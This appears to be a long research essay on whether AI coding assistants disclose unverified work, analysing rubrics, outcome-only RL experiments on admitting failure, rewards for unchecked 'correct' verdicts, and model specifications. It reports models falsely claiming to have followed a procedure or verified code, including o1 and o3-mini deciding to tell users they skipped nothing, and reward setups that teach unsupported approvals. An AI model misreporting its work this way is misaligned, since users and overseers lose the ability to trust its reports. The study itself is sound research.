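How much this matters depends on what the reader would do with the information. Suppose trying the function takes two minutes and always reveals any defect. Trying it is worthwhile if the chance of a defect, multiplied by the time an unnoticed defect would waste, exceeds two minutes.

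| Time an unnoticed defect would waste | Reader knows it was tested | Reader knows it was not tested | Reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Use it | Use it | Use it |
| 30 minutes | Use it | Try it first | Try it first |
| 2 hours | Try it first | Try it first | Try it first |

In the middle row, a reader who tries every function saves an average of 0.7 minutes per function, compared with never trying any. A reader who can rely on accurate notes tries only the untested half and saves 1.25 minutes. A reader who wrongly assumes that every function was tested saves no time. Reading "I have not run this" takes a few seconds, which is much less time than the note saves.

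In the top row, the note is accurate but makes no difference, because the reader should use the function either way. In the bottom row, a careful reader should try the function even if the assistant has tested it, but a note can still help if it says what to try.

### Three notes on the date function

A grading rule could therefore judge a note by whether it changes what the reader does next. Suppose a user wants a function to convert the dates in a table of customer records. The assistant can't run code, and it adds one of three notes to the same function.

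The first note is generic: "AI-generated code may contain errors, so please review it carefully." It would be equally true of any other function, including one the assistant had tested thoroughly. It gives the reader no reason to review this code in particular and no idea where to look. A rubric can reasonably penalize this note, at least mildly, because it takes up space and leads readers to skip the last line.

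The second note is specific but irrelevant: "I have not measured how fast this runs on files with millions of rows." The table has 4,000 rows, so the reader will rightly ignore the note. It deserves no credit here, although it would be valuable to someone with a very large file. A criterion that rewarded disclosing any unperformed check would still give it credit, and an assistant trained on that criterion could fill its answers with true statements about irrelevant checks.

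The third note is specific enough to act on: "I have not run this. Before you convert the table, check that 03/04/25 comes out as 3 April and not 4 March." The reader now knows that the code is untested, which input is most likely to cause trouble, and what the correct result looks like. The check takes seconds, whereas a mistake could silently corrupt every ambiguous date in the table. If quality includes the user's results, a rubric that penalizes this note makes the answer worse.

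The ban the Kimi Team describes would probably penalize all three notes, and a rubric with no criterion for notes would not distinguish between them. Kimi's core rubrics are also general, but the second note can be useless to one user and important to another. Rubricon writes a new rubric for each prompt, so it is better placed to tell these cases apart.

Its published examples fit this test surprisingly well. In one, a user described a friend who had eaten peanuts and had a swollen throat and trouble breathing. Rubricon removed a criterion against stating with absolute certainty whether the condition was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The criterion favored an answer that said "could be anaphylaxis" over one that said it was, but the user should call an ambulance in either case. In the lidocaine example, Rubricon kept a criterion that rewarded answers for saying that local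 availability wasn't guaranteed and suggesting ways to confirm it. That uncertainty gives the user a reason to ask at the nearest clinic or pharmacy. These are only two examples, which the researchers chose to illustrate their method, and the pruning prompt never mentions the reader's next step.

Part of Rubricon's process applies a narrower test. When a model reviews an answer for missing details, its instructions suggest asking whether the answer would still be correct without the detail. If it would, and the detail concerns something the user didn't raise, the reviewer should leave it out. "I have not run this" would often fail that test, because correct code stays correct without the note. The same instructions list verification steps among the things a good answer may need, so a reviewer could still ask for the third note. The case for that note would be much clearer if the reviewer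 asked "would the user do the same thing next?" instead of "would the answer still be correct?"

The reliance experiments in the previous section don't show whether real readers would act on the third note, because they tested hedges, and participants decided whether to accept an answer, not which check to run. A researcher could test this by giving participants the date function with one of the three notes or none, and recording how many try an ambiguous date before converting the table. If the argument is right, the generic note should do little better than no note.

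A rubric writer could turn the test into a criterion such as "Tells the user to try an ambiguous date before converting the table". Because this requirement is positive and specific, it should survive Rubricon's pruning better than "Discloses that the code is untested". However, it would unfairly penalize an assistant that had already tried those dates and had nothing to disclose. Accepting either a reported test result or a note that the test is still needed would fix this, but an assistant that had run nothing could then pass by writing "I tried 03/04/25 and it works". No wording of the criterion can prevent this while the grader sees only the answer.

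## What happens to the notes when training rewards only the outcome?

An outcome-only reward gives an answer the same score with or without a verification note, so it neither encourages nor discourages the note. In experiments on a related behavior, admitting failure, the behavior still changed under such a reward, and copies of one model given the same training ranged from mostly candid to mostly silent or falsely confident. Training consistently pushes models toward unsupported claims in two other situations, when they forfeit credit by admitting ignorance and when they are rewarded for claims that nothing has checked.

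An outcome-only reward makes the score gap d from the earlier derivation zero. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best-scoring model writes the note exactly as often as the starting model did. Without that penalty, a model that always writes the note scores the same as one that never does. Several current recipes for training on automatically checked tasks leave out the penalty, as Feng and colleagues did in their main experiments.

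### When admitting ignorance costs the point

Sometimes a verification note takes the place of an answer. Suppose a test question is how many people took part in a study, and the assistant cannot open the paper. If it replies "I have not seen the paper", it has failed to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

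The assistant might keep both the point and the note by writing "I have not seen the paper, but my guess is 240", if the grader checks only the number. A grader that treats any expression of doubt as a refusal would not award the point.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a model has to write a software patch that passes unit tests. The scoring discourages the model from declining to submit a patch, but not from describing how it wrote one. A patch still passes if the model adds that it never ran the tests.

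Benchmarks can have a similar effect to training rewards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that developers effectively optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. On the factual test SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Transluce uses the same reasoning when it suggests that outcome-based training gave o3 little incentive to admit ignorance.

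The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points and guessing pays only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues would also state the penalty in the question, so that the model knows how cautious to be. Stating it was not enough to make the models of the time cautious. With penalties of 3 or 9 points per error, all four frontier models in the 2026 study scored below zero on SimpleQA, so each would have done better by never answering.

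When used as a training reward, the same penalty can make a model decline too often. In *Honesty Is a Race*, by Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov, a small model solved school math problems and could answer "I don't know". It got 70.1% of its answers right, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34 points. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model declined 1% to 3% of new problems. After training with four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

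### Twenty retrainings of one model

Feng and colleagues studied what happens to a model's admissions of failure when training neither rewards nor penalizes them. The results apply to verification notes only by analogy.

Their main task, Countdown, gives the model four numbers and a target. The model must use each number exactly once in a calculation that reaches the target, and a program checks the result. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended with an accurate admission. They then ran 300 steps of GRPO, rewarding the model only for solving the problem. They ran this second stage 20 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the problems and the answers the model samples.

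A failed attempt could end in three ways. In one sample, the model wrote that it had found no exact solution. In another, it submitted a wrong formula without comment. In a third, it came close to a false verification claim by writing out a check that 18 − 5 − 3 equals 10 but submitting 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15.

Across the 20 runs, the share of failures that the model disclosed ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, while the share of problems it solved stayed between 34.0% and 49.0%. The disclosure rate had a standard deviation of 18.5 points, whereas chance in sampling the test answers would produce only about 3 points. Disclosure rates were not noticeably higher or lower in runs that solved more problems. Between 9% and 28% of failures, depending on the run, came with a false claim of success.

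Average disclosure fell only slightly, from 67.7% in the starting model to 62.8% after training, with ten runs above the starting model and ten below. Results varied too much across the 20 runs to estimate the average change precisely. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 4, so these runs don't rule out a modest reduction in disclosure from outcome-only training.

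The researchers chose the 20 test problems because the starting model failed them and disclosed the failure. Disclosure also ranged from 12% to 88% on 80 other problems, so this choice did not cause the spread. The next table gives the ranges for the main experiment and several variations.

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
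| OLMo-2 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Countdown | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown, PPO instead of GRPO | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% |

On the shortest-path task, the starting model admitted 9 of 75 failures (12%), but some training runs ended with admission rates near 99%. Outcome-only training can therefore make admissions much more common as well as much rarer. The 32B model had no special training in admitting failure and did so because the prompt asked it to. A search for set phrases missed many of its admissions, and a corrected estimate puts the range of its admission rates at 17–100%.

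The spread was much smaller with PPO, although those runs also solved fewer problems. In tests with three runs each, a distilled version of Qwen varied little and Microsoft's Phi-4 kept admitting most failures.

### Why the runs diverge

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch of 32 answers for processing. Every division would give the same update in exact arithmetic, but across six divisions, disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the solve rate ranged from 32.7% to 46.3%. Repeating a run with the same division reproduced it exactly in all five attempts, so rounding caused the differences between the runs.

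Early training did not settle the direction either. The researchers saved one run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random choices in later answers. The continuations ended with disclosure rates from 11.2% to 88.0%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, half of which tracked a meaningless phrase instead of an admission. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 points.

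GRPO discourages admissions in one way. It gives every word of an answer the same credit, and admissions appear almost only in failed answers, so an admission becomes less likely whenever a group contains both successes and failures. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 groups they examined. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting admissions from the penalty for failed answers raised disclosure by 19 points. In three larger experiments with 15 to 20 pairs, the average changes were +5.2, +4.5 and −0.6 points, none clearly different from zero. Removing the penalty altogether did not narrow the spread in results and lowered the solve rate by about 6 points.

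This force should be weaker for verification notes, because "I have not run this" can accompany correct code. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't penalize a note for appearing mostly on hard tasks. Training makes the note less likely only if answers with it fail more often than answers without it on the same task. An agent with a code tool could easily produce this pattern, because the answers without the note would be the ones it had tested and repaired. Suppose a group contains four tested functions, which pass 80% of the time on average, and four untested functions with accurate notes, which pass 60% of the time. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the answers with notes would average 0.1 below the group's mean. Training would then discourage the note, but it would also encourage testing, which makes the note unnecessary.

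Feng and colleagues also tested whether the instability was related to failure. They trained models on examples in which the sentence "Thanks for the question." appeared at random half the time. After outcome-only training, the share of answers containing the sentence ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. They then repeated the experiment with prompts that ended in "Marker: A" or "Marker: B" and training examples that contained the sentence only after marker A. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300, even though the sentence did not affect the reward in either experiment.

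A behavior seems to persist better when earlier training has taught the model exactly when to produce it. For verification notes, the cue could be the absence of a test command in the agent's record. A model would probably follow this cue less reliably than a printed marker, because agents' records are long and messy.

A superficial cue can prompt an admission. In the training examples for Countdown, the admission began a new paragraph after the last attempt. When Feng and colleagues inserted that paragraph break for ten trained models, average disclosure rose from 71% to 83% and the standard deviation across runs fell from 15.6 to 6.9 points. Adding a true message that the verifier had rejected the answer brought no consistent further gain. Across a wider set of models and wordings, supplying the first two words of the admission raised disclosure by another 14 points. Starting the admission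 for the models therefore helped more than giving them evidence of failure, although this does not show whether a silent model had recognized its error.

### Holding the behavior in place

With d = 0, a drift penalty should hold the rate of notes near its starting value. Feng and colleagues tested such a penalty, which they call reference anchoring, on failure disclosure. They set β = 0.04 and applied the penalty only to failed answers in the correct format, so that training could still change how the model wrote successful ones.

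In the main Countdown experiment, anchoring cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 points and lowered the solve rate by about 6 points. Slower learning explains part of the drop in standard deviation. At an earlier checkpoint, where the unanchored runs had about the same average solve rate as the anchored ones, their standard deviation was 13.9 points. On the shortest-path task, anchoring reduced the spread by about 70% and the solve rate by 8 points.

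Slower learning may be hard to avoid. Anchoring only the few words around the admission did not measurably reduce the spread, while anchoring the whole failed line of reasoning worked about as well as the full penalty. But a model must change this reasoning to solve more problems, so the penalty probably slows the learning that the reward is meant to produce.

The 7B model was an exception. Anchoring reduced the standard deviation from 28 to 9 points and raised the solve rate by about 7 points, but it also raised average disclosure from 32% to 80%. On a broader measure of how failures ended, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings fell from 21% to 2%. Since anchoring pulls a model toward its starting behavior, the higher average suggests that outcome-only training had reduced the 7B model's average disclosure. Drift around a stable average may therefore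 describe the 1.5B model better than larger ones.

Longer training might also make disclosure drift down to zero or close to it. Three of the 1.5B runs continued to step 600 and ended with disclosure of 3.9%, 0% and 0%, although a broader search for admissions still found them in 10% to 22% of failures. Five 7B runs ranged from 0% to 92% at step 600. One possible reason for the losses is that GRPO can reinforce only what the model still writes, so a run that reaches zero may stay there. In a code experiment, directly rewarding accurate failure reports did not bring them back once the model had stopped producing them.

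Anchoring also preserves the starting model's habits. If earlier training on ratings has removed most notes that output was not verified, anchoring will keep those notes rare.

Detecting drift takes more training runs than detecting a steady push. If raters dislike the note, training on their ratings should make it less frequent in most runs, and a developer could see this in a few of them. If nothing in training favors or discourages the note, its frequency in one run is a poor guide to its frequency in the next. A developer who changes the training recipe, retrains once and finds fewer notes may blame the new recipe for a difference caused by the random seed. With a standard deviation of 18.5 points between runs, detecting a 10-point difference between two recipes with 80% probability would take about 54 runs of each. With the 8.9 points seen under anchoring, it would take about 13. Large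 companies cannot retrain a flagship model 54 times, so they would have to study this on smaller models or measure the notes in every version they release.

### When the reward pays for an unchecked verdict

Some outcome rewards do steadily encourage unsupported claims. A buggy program can pass its tests, so a reward based on tests will sometimes favor approving one. *Honesty Is a Race* examines when this teaches a model to approve programs it could have shown to be wrong. The experiment measures unsupported verdicts, which are more like the claim "this handles every common date format" than like a missing note.

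The model reads a short Python function and a description of what the function should do. It can answer CORRECT, or answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails. Half of the functions are correct and half contain one planted error. CORRECT always earns a reward of b, with no check. BUGGY earns r if the input exposes an error, and 0 otherwise.

On a buggy function, CORRECT always earns b, while BUGGY earns p × r on average, where p is the model's success rate at finding a working counterexample. If only the buggy functions mattered, training would favor the true verdict when pr is greater than b, that is, when r/b is greater than 1/p. One of the two code models, a 3B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, had p = 0.735 before this training, so r/b would have to exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36.

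The correct functions matter too. CORRECT is the right verdict for them, and learning to say it there makes the model more likely to say it about buggy functions. To include this effect, let h be the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a given function. GRPO can change the verdict only if the sampled answers disagree, so the push from each function is proportional to h(1 − h). This factor is 1/4 when the model is evenly split and 0 when it always gives the same verdict. Write W_t for the sum of these factors over the buggy functions and W_o for the sum over the correct ones. The total push toward BUGGY on a buggy function is then proportional to

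W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_oc.

Dividing by W_t × b shows that the push is positive when

p̃·r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_oc/(W_tb).

The terms have the following meanings:

- p̃ is the success rate of the counterexamples, with more weight on functions where the model is undecided. For the coder model it was 0.67, a little below the plain rate p.
- r/b is the payment for a working counterexample relative to the payment for an unchecked CORRECT.
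- The 1 is the break-even point when the correct functions exert no pull.
- c is what the model loses by calling a correct function buggy. In the code task this equals b, so c and b cancel.
- W_o/W_t compares how undecided the model is on correct and on buggy functions. It started at 1.04.
- s measures how far an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy function. It is 0 if the model treats the two groups separately and 1 if it treats them alike.

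For the coder model, 1 + κ started between 1.9 and 2.0, so the true verdict should become more common from the first step only if r/b is at least about 2.9. This condition is approximate because it assumes small training steps and replaces the interactions between individual functions with averages.

The table shows the four 100-step runs of the coder model, all with b = 0.3. Before training, the model classified 66% of buggy functions as buggy and 80% of correct functions as correct.

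| r/b | Buggy called buggy, step 10 | Step 40 | Step 100 | Correct called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.70 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.72 | 51% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| 4.08 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 45% |

The results fit the theory well. At 1.29, just below the simple threshold of 1.36, the model permanently stopped reporting bugs. At 1.70, between the two thresholds, it stopped and then started again. Each row is a single run, which is a weakness because Feng and colleagues' runs varied a lot. But the second code model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed the same pattern.

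### The early dip and the ceiling

The collapse at 1.70 is temporary because κ shrinks during training. The model soon becomes confident about the correct functions, so W_o falls toward zero and their pull fades. After that, only the comparison of pr with b matters, and it favors the true verdict. A developer who stopped this run at step 40 would wrongly conclude that the reward had failed.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder model at the same ratio but only on buggy functions. At step 10 it labeled 92% of them buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But it had no correct functions to learn from, and by step 30 it labeled every correct function buggy too.

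Because the two groups influence each other, there is also an upper limit on a useful reward. If the reward for answering BUGGY on buggy functions is too large, the model starts to give that answer for correct ones. For the coder model, the theory puts this limit at an r/b of about 3, barely above the ratio at which honest verdicts should rise from the start. After training at 4.08, the coder model called only 45% of correct functions correct, and Phi-3.5-mini called 52% correct after the equivalent run. On a test set that was half buggy and half correct, the coder model's overall accuracy was about 73% before training, 77% after training at 2.72 and 69% after training at 4.08.

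A reward for verification notes could need a similar limit. If the reward for writing "I have not run this" were too large, a model might also write it under code it had tested.

### Pay generously, then cut

Training can also raise p, because a reward that checks counterexamples or proofs encourages the model to find better ones. The clearest evidence comes from the logic task described earlier, where models judge whether a statement follows from given facts. Here models can also earn the reward for an unproved "yes", while a "no" still needs a valid proof.

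In one setting, pr/b was 0.95, slightly below the threshold. The model's success rate at proofs then rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised pr/b above the threshold. In all four runs, the rate of true verdicts on statements that did not follow fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov paid for "no" at random, with the same average payment at the start but no check of the proof. In all four control runs, the rate collapsed to between 0% and 1%. The model's honesty therefore depended on the check and not just on the average payment.

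This led the researchers to a schedule called "generous, then cut". A developer first trains the model with a check and a ratio well above the threshold. Once the success rate has risen enough that p × r/b would be greater than 1 at a lower ratio, the developer reduces the ratio to that level.

On a harder version of the logic task, the model's initial success rate p was 66%. At r/b = 1.39, pr/b was therefore 0.92, too low by the simple rule. In three runs that started at this ratio, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. Bottman and Oblomkov then tried a first phase that rewarded only valid proofs, which raised the success rate to 77% and pr/b to 1.07. In three runs that switched to r/b = 1.39 after this phase, the share of honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. They did not test the schedule on code, where the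 ceiling leaves less room for such a phase.

The models that collapsed on the easier logic task could still tell true from false, and training had mostly changed what they reported. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models, which answered "yes" to almost everything. Given one statement that followed from the facts and one that did not, the classifier still ranked the pair correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

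### From puzzles to unrun code

All of these experiments used short, artificial tasks. Bottman and Oblomkov's models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and most of Feng and colleagues' had between 1 and 7 billion. The experiments' rewards also differ from those used to train deployed assistants, which usually mix automatic checks with ratings and rubrics. Such a mixture could reward keeping a note or omitting it, even if the automatic checks alone would reward neither.

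A verification note also differs from the two behaviors in the experiments, admitting failure and exposing a bug, which both require a model to find out that something is wrong. A model only needs to know what it did to write "I have not run this", and a coding agent's record usually shows that. Notes may therefore be easier to tie to a reliable cue than admissions of failure.

Feng and colleagues' method could test this with few changes. A researcher would train a small coding model on examples that include the note only when the record contains no test of the final code. The researcher would then run outcome-only training 20 times with a working code tool and 20 times with the tool switched off in half of the tasks. If the tool always works, the model may test nearly everything and get little practice writing the note. Switching the tool off after training would show whether the model writes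 the note again or presents untested code in the same words it learned to use for tested code.

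## Can a written specification make models keep the notes?

A specification can make models note missing checks more often, but probably only where it names the situation and where training gives a grader both the rule and a way to check whether the model followed it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish two of the best-known specifications, forbid false claims of verification more firmly than they require notes. The experiments below measure lies and false claims about procedure, so they apply to omitted notes only by analogy.

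### What the two documents require

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's written specification, on October 29, 2026. The revision organizes the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant that writes "tested and working" under a date function it never ran breaks that rule. It is less clear whether silence breaks it, because an answer that doesn't mention testing contains nothing untrue.

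OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, prohibited models from misleading users by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Leaving out "I have not run this" could break this rule if the user is about to use the code to convert a table of customer records. But the rule covers omissions only when they are deliberate, and training can make the note rare without the model deliberately leaving it out.

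OpenAI has also added narrower rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A rule about limits suits an assistant that has no code tool, but less so an agent that could have run the tests and didn't. Since September 2025, the Spec has also told agents to minimize and disclose irreversible actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October 2026 text with the previous one and found that OpenAI had moved the principle on side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level. That principle concerns actions an agent took, so it doesn't cover a skipped test, which has no side effects to disclose.

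In one of the new examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee canceled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, separates bans from duties more clearly. It says Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by creating false impressions with technically true statements. Claude should also share relevant information by default, but other considerations can outweigh this, such as the information not being useful enough. The constitution lists honesty about what Claude did and did not do among the marks of good professional work. This comes close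 to requiring a note such as "I have not run this", although a model could satisfy a narrow reading by telling the truth only when someone asks.

A note's place in the hierarchy of rules matters too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override, whereas implicit signals can override guidelines on tone and style. If a company building a coding product asks for brief, upbeat answers, a model would drop the note if it treats it as a matter of style, but should keep it if it treats it as part of being truthful.

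### How a text reaches a model

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes intended behavior but not the details of training, and a developer can use the text in several ways, so an outsider usually can't tell whether or how a particular sentence affects a model.

The most direct way to apply a written specification is to put it in the instructions to raters, who would then learn to prefer an accurate note to a bare answer. Neither company appears to have published current instructions that tell raters how to grade such notes. The closest published example, the annotator instructions in the metacognitive feedback study described earlier, is about hedges.

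A developer can also give the specification to an AI judge as its grading standard. The effect depends on the wording, and the Kimi K2 rules against disclaimers show that a written standard can discourage notes as easily as encourage them.

The developer can also use the specification to create training examples, by showing a model the rule, collecting answers that follow it, and training on those answers. For the date function, the examples would include the note only when the record contained no test of the final code. This consistency matters because Feng and colleagues found that a phrase tied to an explicit cue survived later training much better than one that appeared at random.

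OpenAI trained its o-series models with deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about the specification before it answers. As Halstead and Westover describe it, the developer first trains the model on examples of reasoning based on the Spec, then uses reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning task relates to one aspect of the Spec, and a reward model scores the answer for adherence to that aspect. If a coding task tests whether the model follows instructions, omitting a verification note may not lower the score, even if the Spec's honesty section requires one.

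Finally, a user or developer can supply the rule when the model is in use, without any training.

### When the grader cannot see the procedure

The reward model in deliberative alignment is given the answer but not the chain of thought, so it can't detect a false claim to have followed a requested procedure. Halstead and Westover's argument, mentioned earlier, is based on this, though they note that such a claim benefits the model mainly when it expects its answer to be right.

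Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to factor 6,340,427 by running a short program exactly as written. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so the program would have to try 1,860 divisors before it found the smaller factor. The model almost always concluded that the number was prime, and often assured the user that it had skipped nothing. In one conversation, the summary of its reasoning showed the model noticing that it had skipped steps and then deciding to tell the user that it hadn't. Halstead and Westover chose that conversation because it was so blatant.

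When no comment called the number prime, o3-mini gave false assurances much less often, as expected from the qualification. But it still almost always answered that the number was prime.

A second experiment compared two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1. According to Halstead and Westover, only o1 had gone through the reinforcement-learning stage of deliberative alignment. They collected about 30 responses from each model to each of five versions of the prompt. The "neither" column covers replies that made no claim about the procedure (usually just a number) and requests that failed because of usage limits.

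| Hint in the code | o1-preview: admitted / false claim / neither | o1: admitted / false claim / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output given | 19 / 3 / 9 | 0 / 9 / 21 |
| Expected output given, question reworded | 19 / 9 / 2 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| Comment that the number is prime | 11 / 12 / 7 | 1 / 26 / 3 |
| None | 3 / 15 / 12 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| None, with a separate section for self-assessment | 8 / 22 / 0 | 2 / 28 / 0 |

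In total, o1-preview admitted skipping steps in 40% of its responses and made false claims in another 40%. For o1, the figures were 2% and 82%. The text of the post gives much lower rates of lying, 6.7% for o1-preview and 27% for o1, which don't match these counts, but o1 does worse by either measure.

The gap is too large to be explained by chance. But o1 may also have had more training in reasoning, as Halstead and Westover acknowledge, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden chain of thought. The o3-mini pattern also didn't recur. Two of the prompts differed only in the comment that the number was prime, and removing that comment made false claims slightly more common in both models. Confidence in the answer may therefore matter less than argued.

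The wording of the question may have mattered for o1-preview. It admitted the shortcut most often when the prompt asked whether it had violated instructions by failing to try every number, and less often when the prompt asked more generally about skipped steps. The hints in the code also differed between these prompts, so the wording may not explain the difference. o1 admitted the shortcut at most occasionally with either wording.

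Another explanation, from Halstead and Westover, is that the model is confused about the Spec. The rule against lying had only user-level authority, and a later instruction at the same level can supersede an earlier one. A model might therefore take an absurd request, such as trying about 2,500 divisors by hand, as an invitation to pretend. This reading seems strained under OpenAI's account from March 2026, because asking for a procedure is not an explicit request for a false report. If confusion were the cause, more capable models trained on the same text should lie less often, but o1 lied more. That comparison has too many confounds to rule out confusion.

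OpenAI had a reason to hide the chain of thought from the grader. If the reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. The grader can check most verification notes against the agent's command log alone, so the reasoning could stay hidden. The factorization task is harder to grade because the only record of the "check" is in the reasoning.

### Training on examples of honesty

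General training in honesty can reduce lies in situations that the examples don't cover. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues compared methods on five groups of tests at Anthropic. They defined a lie as a statement that the model believes is false. Two of the groups used an ordinary Claude model under pressure, for example one playing a campaign worker who has to win over a voter. The other three used models that the researchers had trained to lie or conceal something, such as a secret instruction.

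The training examples came from about 10,000 invented system prompts that encouraged deception. One instructed an automotive assistant to play down serious faults. In half the examples, the user asked whether the assistant had deceptive goals, and it disclosed them. In the other half, the assistant had already given dangerous advice about grinding brakes, and it confessed when the user asked whether that advice was honest.

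Training on these examples raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that put the model in an "honest-only" mode raised the rate to 65%. As a control, Wang and colleagues also trained the models on unrelated material, including code and web text. That training had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement did not come only from overwriting the models' training to lie.

The results varied widely across tests. With the best combination, honesty reached about 80% or more on three tests. On the test that asked a model about a hidden goal, fine-tuning reached 36% and prompting 10%. More elaborate methods, such as adding an "honesty" direction to the model's internal activations, did worse than simple training and prompts. The low starting rate isn't typical of ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which the models often lied. One test included only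 questions that the model had answered dishonestly, so its starting rate was zero.

The most encouraging result for a specification is that training a model to be honest only in its special mode also made it more honest in its usual one. A developer who can't write an example for every kind of unchecked work might get some benefit from examples about other subjects.

But the examples teach the model to tell the truth when a user asks whether its advice was honest. A verification note has to appear without a question, and none of the five tests scored a model for volunteering that it had skipped a step. A model could score 100% on these tests, answer "No" whenever someone asks "Did you run this?", and still deliver every untested function without a note. To find out whether the training carries over to unprompted notes, a researcher could take the code tool away from the honesty-trained model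 and count the notes in its answers to ordinary coding requests.

### Instructions at the time of use

A user who wants notes can ask for them, though asking for evidence may work better. In its guide to the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to have the agent show evidence "rather than asserting success". The evidence can be test output, a command with its result, or a screenshot.

A reader who asks for test output and gets none knows that something is missing, when they might otherwise assume that the code works. The output still has to come from the final version of the code. In the AgentSWE study, several agents vouched for programs that they had changed after the last test, and real output from an earlier version would have made those claims more convincing.

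An agent may ignore a standing instruction to keep the notes, or a team might delete it. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and a team could add the line "End each report with the most important check you did not run". Anthropic's guide describes such instructions as advisory and warns that the agent may ignore half of the file if it grows too long. It also recommends deleting any line whose removal wouldn't lead to mistakes. A team could easily delete the line about notes on that advice, because the code is the same without it.

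Hooks are stricter because they are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, whatever the model decides. A hook can run the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and send it back to work until they pass. But after eight refusals in a row, the software lets the agent stop anyway. The hook then no longer guarantees anything about the work, just when the user most needs an accurate report. A team could write a second hook that refuses any final message without a note if the record contains no test after the last edit.

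Asking for gaps can also produce unhelpful reports. In its guide, Anthropic warns that a reviewing agent told to find problems will usually report some even when the work is sound. An agent told to list everything it didn't test would probably produce a long list of mostly irrelevant items. Anthropic recommends asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements, and the same limit would suit notes about what wasn't verified.

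### How closely models follow the text

OpenAI tests its models against the Spec with a set of short scenarios. Guo and Wolfe (2026) report in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that later GPT-5 models have overall compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. The documentation for the test suite, *model spec evals*, shows a sample run in which the older, smaller GPT-4o mini complied in 62.2% of 587 cases. Its scores by section ranged from 39.3% for doing the best work to 70.3% for style.

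In that run, the AI judge, GPT-5, read about 33 million tokens (words and parts of words), or nearly 56,000 for each answer. The answers averaged only about 360 tokens, so the judge probably received a large part of the Spec each time. But it can check a rule about reporting work only when the scenario itself establishes what the model did.

These scores don't show how often models write verification notes. The suite is designed to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a few examples each, so it provides very little data on any one rule. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report a result for each behavior in the Spec, or explain why they have none. It notes that OpenAI already divides honesty into parts such as "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty". Whether a model reports what it did not do would need a separate score, because a model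 could do well on both of those parts and still leave out the notes.

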